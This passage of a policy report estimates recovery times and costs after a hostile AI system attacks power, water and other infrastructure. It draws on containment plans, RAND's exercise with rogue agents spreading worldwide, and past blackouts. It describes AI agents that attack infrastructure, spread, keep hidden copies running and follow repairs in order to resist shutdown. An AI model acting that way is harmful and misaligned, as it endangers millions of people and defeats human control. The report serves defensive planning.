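Newer models are more capable, but they still fail against some targets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The security company Irregular also tested Astra and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings could be true, and many small water systems are neither well protected nor hardened.

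These tests measure whether a model can break into a system, not whether it could hold off a repair crew for a month. Holding off repairs may be harder because the defenders would already know about the attack and could disconnect equipment.

### Containment before repair

Gruetzemacher's plan is to contain a hostile AI system, neutralize it and then recover, in that order. Containment cuts off something the system needs to operate, such as data centers or networks. People would lift it only after making sure the system could not start again, because lifting it too early would mean having to contain the system again. OpenAI's experience supports this on a small scale, because it restarted its tests before it understood what the agents were doing.

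He groups containment measures into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Measures against a hostile AI system |
|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems, up to a single data center |
| 1 | Shutting down networks or many data centers, with help from other countries |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production |

If AI systems accidentally triggered one another by reacting too fast for people to follow, as trading programs can in a market crash, an automatic cutoff could separate them and people could soon reset it, so recovery might be fairly quick. With a hostile system, people would have to keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

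Containment could itself cause severe damage. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for even a few days could seriously disrupt supply chains, and that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect the supply of medicine, food and water to billions of people. He would reserve it for cases in which humanity was about to lose control permanently. More generally, he argues that officials should use a class of measures only when the attack does about as much damage as the measures would.

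Suppose an attack costs a country $500 million a day and would last 30 days if nobody contained it, for a total of $15 billion. If shutting down the country's networks costs $2 billion a day, the shutdown saves money only if defenders neutralize the attacker within seven and a half days. If the attacker is still active on the eighth day, officials can't switch the networks back on to save money, because the attack would resume.

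Containment can also slow the repair directly. Gruetzemacher suggests that grid operators might be able to restore power while leaving networks off. But they would then have to restart without much of their SCADA, and perhaps without ordinary phones, unless they owned separate communication lines. The eight American operators in the 2017 study expected a restart like this to take longer.

He also says that replacing the network and computing equipment altogether would be a more certain way to neutralize an attacker, but extremely expensive. He thinks governments would be unlikely to do this unless the damage were already close to existential.

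The order he recommends makes sense, but it is untested, and he doesn't explain how people would detect the attacker or verify that it had gone. How long containment lasts and how much it costs may depend largely on how hard it is to verify this.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that the research organization RAND ran to test how officials might handle such decisions. The 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former officials and the rest analysts, played senior members of the US National Security Council.

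The scenario began with a cyberattack that hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They favored preparing for military action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, if China had attacked, but wanted China's help in shutting down networks if an AI system had done it, and they could not easily do both. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

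All four groups wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they did not know which systems those were or whether the government could shut them down. They also thought the attack might have damaged critical infrastructure too badly to recover easily, and they asked for backup systems to replace it. One group said the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications too. The groups considered counterattacks ranging from isolating a data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could destroy some of the equipment crews would need for the recovery.

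The exercise is useful evidence of what officials would not know in the first week, but it can't show how long repairs would take because it involved no actual repairs. The scenario also told participants that the agents had already spread worldwide, which partly explains their pessimism about stopping the agents. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to identify gaps in US preparations, not to estimate how likely such an attack is.

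### Reasons recovery might be no slower

Unlike a human attacker, an AI attacker needs electricity, computers and usually a network to keep running. If it blacks out the region around its own data centers, it will stop when their backup fuel runs out. An AI that needed to keep running would therefore have a reason to leave some of the grid alone. This dependence offers less protection if the AI runs in another country or has copies in many places.

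One shutdown might also end the attack everywhere. OpenAI was able to stop hundreds of agents because they ran on computers it controlled, though it needed more than a week to find everything. A company could not do the same with copies running on other people's machines. Nobody has shown that an AI system could keep enough copies running, undetected, to attack a country's infrastructure for months.

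Human attackers adapt as well, so past recovery times already include some of this delay. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 switched accounts when operators disabled the first one. An AI system would differ mostly in how many places it could watch at once. Hundreds of agents might be able to follow repairs at 500 utilities, which a small team of people can't do. That is an inference from the number of agents in July, which were all working on similar tasks.

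Manual operation limits what any of these attackers can do, as it did in Ukraine. Where crews can run equipment by hand, an adaptive attacker might hardly delay service restoration, even if evicting it and rebuilding clean systems took many months longer. Customers would wait much longer where manual operation isn't possible.

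## Estimating the time and cost of recovery from an AI attack

Past cyberattacks and blackouts provide many of the numbers needed to estimate recovery time and cost, although an AI attack on several sectors at once would not match any of them.

| Case | Damage | Service back | Full recovery | Cost | Work by hand | Limiting resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Control computers wiped, converters ruined | 6 hours | Over 2 months | Unknown | Yes | Field crews |
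| Maersk, 2017 | Most computers wiped | 5 days (partly) | 3 months | $250–300 million | Yes, at 80% of volume | User directory, engineers |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Computers locked | 2.5 weeks (near-normal output) | At least 3 months | About $80 million | Yes, in most divisions | Clean computers |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Office computers locked | 5.5 days | Months | Unknown | A tenth of normal flow | Confidence that the pipeline was safe |
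| Ukraine's grid, since 2022 | Transformers and power stations destroyed | 2 days (70% of demand, November 2022) | Not reached | $20.5 billion by end of 2024, all energy | Rerouting | Transformers, safety from new strikes |
| Spain, 2025 | Almost none | 18.5 hours | No major rebuild | €1.6–4.5 billion | Partly | Power stations that can start alone |
| UNFI, 2025 | Systems taken offline | 10 days (ordering) | About 6 weeks | About $76 million | Partly | Ordering software |
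| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Systems shut down | 5 weeks (first cars) | At least 11 weeks | £1.3–1.9 billion, whole UK | No | Trusted computers |
| Asahi, 2025 | Files encrypted | 3 days (brewing) | About 6 months | About $250 million | Yes, by phone and fax | Security checks |
| Braham's water, 2026 | Well controls disabled | 90 minutes | Over 8 days | Unknown | Yes | Two operators |

In all the cyberattacks, some service came back well before the rebuild was complete. A shortage of heavy equipment delayed recovery only in Ukraine after 2022, where missiles and drones did the damage. Elsewhere, companies mostly lacked skilled people or computers they could trust.

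The ten cases differ most in how quickly service returned, from 90 minutes to five weeks, and much of that difference comes from whether staff could work by hand. Their average would therefore be a poor forecast for any particular attack, and estimating each part of the recovery separately is better.

### Labor time

Much of the work consists of sending crews to sites. The time this takes is:

Days of work = (sites × hours per site) ÷ (crews × hours worked per day)

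If 2,000 substations each need six hours, including the drive, the job takes 12,000 crew-hours. A hundred crews working 12-hour days would finish in ten days.

If crews take ten days to reconnect all customers, working at a steady pace, the average wait is five days. Starting with the substations that supply the most customers shortens the average. For example, if a fifth of the substations supply 60 percent of customers, crews could finish those in two days and the average wait would fall to three days, although the last customer would still wait ten.

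The formula works only if any crew can do any job, each site needs only one visit, and crews never have to wait for parts, permission or one another. If specialists must check the controller software for every site and can check 150 sites a day, the job takes more than 13 days, and adding crews doesn't shorten it. The formula also fails for a black start, because crews must energize the substations on a cranking path in order.

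Crews may be unable to start work if police close off a site. The National Academies committee reported in 2017 that efforts to classify some utility workers as first responders had stalled over liability. It also warned that restoration plans may rely on a particular power route that turns out to be damaged.

### Failed restarts

If an attacker is still active, operators may have to restart the system more than once. Let A be the number of days each attempt takes and p the probability that it fails. Operators always make a first attempt, make a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. These add up to 1 ÷ (1 − p) attempts on average, so:

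Expected days = A ÷ (1 − p)

The table uses attempts of seven days.

| Chance that an attempt fails | Average time | Time that is enough in at least 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 days | 14 days |
| 50% | 14 days | 28 days |
| 80% | 35 days | 77 days |
| 90% | 70 days | 154 days |

A town that stocks enough fuel for the average recovery time could easily run out. At an 80 percent failure rate, there is a one-in-three chance that power is still off after 35 days.

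The formula assumes that each failure wastes the whole attempt and that the chance of failure never changes. But defenders usually learn from a failure. If the chance of failure starts at 80 percent and halves after every attempt, the average time falls from 35 days to about 15. If each failure instead wrecks more equipment, later attempts take longer and the formula underestimates the recovery time.

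The formula can also help operators decide how much checking to do before a restart. Suppose two extra days of checks cut the chance of failure from 80 to 50 percent. Each attempt then takes nine days instead of seven, but the average total time drops from 35 days to 18. If the checks only cut the chance from 10 to 5 percent, the average rises from about eight days to nine and a half. Extra checks are worthwhile when failure is likely, but operators won't know the odds in advance, and no past attack provides a good estimate of them.

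### What an hour without power costs

The total cost has four parts:

Cost = (customer-hours without power × value per hour) + rebuilding + replacement + losses passed on

The calculation in parentheses is a standard way to estimate what a blackout costs customers, and *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) uses it for storms and other large outages. It requires the number of customers without power in each hour. Multiplying the total number affected by the length of the whole event can give a far higher figure. For example, *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* lists the 2021 Texas blackouts as affecting about 4 million households and lasting 14 days, which would give 1.3 billion household-hours. But most Texans got power back much sooner. If the average household went without power for two days, the true figure would be 192 million, a seventh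 as much. The study itself uses hourly data.

The value of lost load is the value customers place on electricity that isn't delivered, and economists' figures for it vary widely. *Co-optimization of Short- and Long-term Decisions for the Transmission Grid's Resilience* (2025) assumes $6,000 per megawatt-hour, in line with a 2013 study for the Texas grid operator. *Long-duration electricity storage needs for coping with Dunkelflaute events in Europe* (2024) tests values from €1,000 to €20,000 and considers the higher ones more plausible. At $6,000 per megawatt-hour, an outage costs $18 per customer-hour if the average customer, counting both businesses and homes, uses 3 kilowatts.

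That value changes during a long blackout. A factory loses the batch on its production line in the first minutes, and because such losses happen only once, the average value per hour falls with time for most businesses. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), the technical appendix to a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, puts the value for shops and wholesalers at about $81 per kilowatt-hour in a four-hour outage and $37 in a 48-hour one. For households it rises from $1.70 to $2.21, perhaps because food spoils and homes become too hot or cold.

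After a week or two, costs can rise again as generators run out of fuel, medicines run low and businesses run out of cash. Two recent American studies cover outages long enough to check this. In *A Method to estimate the economy-wide consequences*, Sue Wing, Larsen and colleagues surveyed customers of an Illinois utility and used the answers in a model of the regional economy. Baik, LaCommare and colleagues used surveys to estimate customers' direct costs in Puerto Rico. The daily costs below come from subtracting each study's total for a shorter outage from its total for a longer one.

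| Place | Total cost | Cost per additional day |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Illinois | 1 day: $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| | 3 days: $3.7 billion | $0.95 billion (days 2–3) |
| | 14 days: $15.2 billion | $1.05 billion (days 4–14) |
| Puerto Rico | 1 day: $1 billion | $1 billion |
| | 14 days: $5 billion | $0.3 billion (days 2–14) |
| | 30 days: $29 billion | $1.5 billion (days 15–30) |

Multiplying Puerto Rico's first-day cost by 14 would give almost three times the study's estimate for two weeks. In the second half of the month, the average day costs about five times as much as in the first two weeks. The exact ratio is uncertain because the published totals are rounded, but the rise is too large to be a result of rounding.

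Both studies rely on people's answers about blackouts, which in Illinois were hypothetical. Customers in Puerto Rico have had outages of more than a month, so they may be better at judging what one costs. Larsen, Carvallo and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Power Outage Economics Tool* that the Illinois utility, Commonwealth Edison, paid for the research there. A utility can use a high estimate to justify spending on its grid. USC Price School gives an upper figure of $17.1 billion for a two-week outage. More than 70 percent of that comes from the ways people cope, which can include renting generators or moving production elsewhere.

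Common tools for estimating the cost of shorter blackouts are little help here. The ICE Calculator, which many American utilities use, covers local outages of up to 24 hours, according to T&D World's *Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory Help Utilities Understand Power Outage Costs*. *Optimal Distribution System Restoration via Tractable Modeling of Decision-Dependent Interruption Cost* (2024) found that, in the calculator's results, an extra hour without power typically costs more after eight hours than after 16. Extending that decline to a month would miss the later increase found in Puerto Rico.

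Northern Illinois has about 4 million customers and Puerto Rico about 1.5 million, so the totals work out to about $19 per customer-hour on the first day in Illinois, $11 on average over two weeks there, and $42 in the second half of a month in Puerto Rico. A range of $10 to $40, with $20 as a central value, covers most of this evidence.

### Three attacks on one region

Imagine an American region with 10 million people, 4 million electricity customers, 2,000 substations and an economy that produces $2 billion a day. The grids around it still work. The region could suffer three kinds of attack:

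- In a switching attack, the attacker opens breakers and blacks out the region, but the control systems still work.
- In a wiping attack, the attacker erases control systems at the power company and at 200 other organizations, including water utilities, food wholesalers and factories.
- In a destructive attack, the attacker also ruins large transformers and keeps attacking during the repair.

All the inputs below are assumptions, given as low, central and high values.

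| Assumed input | Switching attack | Wiping attack | Destructive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until everyone has power | 6 hours / 18 hours / 4 days | 2.5 / 5 / 10 days | 10 / 14 / 35 days |
| Business output lost after power returns | None | 2% for 10 days / 5% for 30 / 10% for 60 | 2% for 20 days / 5% for 60 / 10% for 120 |
| Electricity demand unmet during later rationing | None | None | 0.5% for 3 months / 1% for 12 / 2.5% for 24 |
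| Checking and rebuilding systems | $20 / $50 / $200 million | $0.2 / $1 / $5 billion | $0.2 / $1 / $5 billion |
| Large transformers to replace, at $10 million each | None | None | 10 / 30 / 60 |
| Value per customer-hour | $10 / $20 / $40 | $10 / $20 / $40 | $10 / $20 / $40 |
| Losses passed on outside the region, as a share of lost service and output | 10% / 25% / 50% | 10% / 25% / 50% | 10% / 25% / 50% |

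The blackout times for the switching attack are roughly those of Ukraine in 2015, Spain in 2025 and the slowest parts of the United States in 2003. The times for the wiping attack come from the labor formula, assuming 100 crews work 12-hour days and spend 1.5, three or six hours at each substation. The times for the destructive attack come from the restart formula, assuming each attempt takes seven days and fails 30, 50 or 80 percent of the time.

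If power returns at a steady pace, the average customer waits half as long as the last one. In the central wiping case, 4 million customers wait an average of 60 hours, or 240 million customer-hours in total. At $20 per customer-hour, the blackout costs $4.8 billion. Businesses lose another $3 billion of output after the power returns because their own systems still don't work, which brings the losses to $7.8 billion. Knock-on losses add 25 percent to that and rebuilding adds $1 billion, for a total of about $11 billion.

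| Attack | Everyone has power | Full recovery | Low cost | Central cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 6 hours to 4 days | 10 days to 2 months | $0.15 billion | $1 billion | $12 billion |
| Wiping | 2.5 to 10 days | 2 to 6 months | $2 billion | $11 billion | $52 billion |
| Destructive | 10 to 35 days | 9 months to 4 years | $7 billion | $34 billion | $250 billion |

Full recovery from the switching attack takes at least ten days because crews have to inspect all 2,000 substations, at six hours each, even if nothing is wrong. For the wiping attack, the range assumes that 50 specialist teams share the 200 organizations and spend two to six weeks at each. Recovery from the destructive attack ends when the last transformer is replaced, which could take nine months for an urgent order or four years for the largest units.

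Estimates of the cost of Spain's blackout range from €1.6 billion to €4.5 billion, or about €33 to €94 per person. At that rate, a switching attack affecting 10 million people would cost €330 million to €940 million, so the central estimate of $1 billion is reasonable but near the top of the range. There is no similar check for the destructive attack, and its figures are much less certain.

Adding the cost of a blackout to the cost of broken equipment may also understate their combined effect. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos, 2026) found that simultaneous and cascading failures degraded a model grid nearly eight times as much as isolated ones. The paper measured degradation with its own index, so the factor of eight does not apply directly to repair times or costs.

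The high totals assume that every input is bad at once. Because the inputs are connected, this is more likely than if they were independent. If restarts keep failing, the blackout lasts longer, and a longer blackout can raise the cost of each hour.

These totals leave out deaths and the cost of any wider network shutdown to contain the attacker. They apply only if outside help can reach the region. If neighboring regions had also lost power, recovering from even the switching attack would require a black start and could take much longer.

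### Which assumptions matter most

The estimated total cost of the destructive attack is $34 billion when every input is at its central value. The next table shows how that total changes when each input changes on its own.

| Input changed | Total at low value | Total at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Value per customer-hour ($10 to $40) | $22 billion | $60 billion |
| Chance that a restart fails (30% to 80%) | $30 billion | $60 billion |
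| Demand unmet during rationing (0.5% to 2.5%) | $30 billion | $48 billion |
| Length of rationing (3 to 24 months) | $28 billion | $43 billion |
| Days of lost business output (20 to 120) | $29 billion | $42 billion |
| Share of business output lost (2% to 10%) | $30 billion | $42 billion |
| Losses passed on (10% to 50%) | $30 billion | $41 billion |
| Rebuilding ($0.2 to $5 billion) | $34 billion | $38 billion |
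| Transformers to buy (10 to 60) | $34 billion | $35 billion |

The estimated total cost depends most on the value assigned to an hour of electricity. The results of *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of when to send repair crews ahead of storms, were also most sensitive to this value. Varying it across the plausible range changed the estimated benefit tenfold, while varying the assumed speed-up in repairs changed it fivefold.

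The chance of a failed restart has the next-largest effect on cost and the largest effect on how long the blackout lasts. Its effect on cost could be larger than the table shows, because the 80 percent limit is a guess. At 90 percent, the blackout would last 70 days on average and the total cost would reach about $102 billion.

Waiting for transformers costs far more than buying them. Thirty transformers cost $300 million, while rationing 1 percent of demand for a year costs $7 billion. If a utility could end the rationing six months sooner by paying double for all 30, it would spend an extra $300 million and save the region about $3.5 billion.

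For the switching attack, the length of the blackout affects the total cost most. Increasing it from six hours to four days raises the central estimate of the total cost from about $0.35 billion to nearly $5 billion. For the wiping attack, the hours of work needed at each substation affect the total as much as the value of electricity does. Doubling the number of crews would halve the blackout and save about $3 billion, if nothing else delayed them.

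### Lloyd's and Cambridge's blackout scenario

The best-known published estimate comes from *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. It describes three versions of a fictional attack in which malicious software damages large generators in July and blacks out 15 northeastern states and Washington, D.C., home to 93 million people.

| Generators damaged | Time to restore 90% of the region | Direct losses | Lost US output over five years |
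|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 weeks | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| 50 | 3 weeks | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| 100 | 4 weeks | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The damaged generators are out of use for an average of 3.5 to 5.5 months, and investigators need a year to find and repair every infected system. Insurers pay between $21 billion and $71 billion, about a third of the direct losses, so most of the cost falls on businesses, households and governments.

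Lloyd's calculated direct losses by multiplying the undelivered electricity by its value in a 48-hour outage. The values came from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria, and the average is about $6.20 per kilowatt-hour in every version, close to the American figure of $6. Because Lloyd's used the same value throughout, its calculation leaves out any rise in costs after the second week.

Even so, the direct losses are plausible for a blackout of this length. They come to about $170 per person per day without power. If the utility's area has 9 million people, the Illinois estimates work out at about $200 per person for a one-day blackout and $120 per person per day for a two-week one.

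The length of the blackout is harder to believe. According to the appendix, attackers would have to take out more than 18,000 megawatts to start causing an outage. If the 50 generators supply about that much, losing them removes supply equal to only about 9 percent of the region's peak demand of 194,000 megawatts. Operators might have to ration electricity on hot days, but the shortage would not be large enough to leave half the region dark for three days. Attackers would have to destroy about 270 generators of the same average size to remove supply equal to half of peak demand.

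In the scenario, the blackout lasts so long largely because power companies refuse to reconnect undamaged generators until they know what happened. The Colonial shutdown makes some delay believable, but if the companies reconnected as quickly as Spain did, the direct loss would be only about $6 billion. They would have a better reason to wait if the attacker returned during the restart. If each restart attempt took three days and failed 70 percent of the time, for example, restoring power would take ten days on average.

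The five-year losses are even less certain. Lloyd's assumed that the affected area would lose all its exports and half its consumption and labor productivity during the blackout, and that confidence would drop by 5, 10 or 20 percent, depending on the version. The resulting totals are four to nearly five times the direct losses, but a different assumption about confidence would change them.

Some of the background data also contain obvious mistakes. The appendix lists a 2012 thunderstorm as cutting off 330,000 megawatts in one part of the region, far more than the whole region uses at its peak. It also counts 515 million electricity customers among the region's 93 million people, perhaps by adding up 12 monthly totals. These mistakes don't affect the direct losses, which Lloyd's calculated from annual electricity use, but they make its estimates of the frequency of large outages unreliable.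 The totals are in 2015 dollars and describe the grid and economy of that time, so they are more useful as a historical estimate than as a forecast.

### Later models

Later studies mostly examine shorter or smaller blackouts. *Stochastic Counterfactual Risk Analysis for the Vulnerability Assessment of Cyber‐Physical Attacks* used the same economic model as Lloyd's to study attacks on Britain's local electricity networks. It considered the effect of lower household spending over a single 24-hour period, so it does not cover the costs of a blackout lasting weeks.

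*Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) models how a blackout from a cyberattack combined with extreme weather changes trade between parts of the economy. It does this instead of using a single value for lost electricity, because that value varies between homes, shops and factories. Such models can capture losses that spread from one industry to another, but they generally assume that prices adjust until supply matches demand. That assumption is doubtful in the first days of a blackout, when shops may be closed and card payments may not work.

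The Illinois and Puerto Rico studies are better sources for the cost of an hour without power, because the researchers surveyed the people who would bear it. But the Illinois study covers outages of at most 14 days and the Puerto Rico study at most 30, and Puerto Rico's figures leave out repair costs and many indirect losses. The high destructive case has a 35-day blackout and two years of rationing, so its cost has to be estimated using values from shorter outages.
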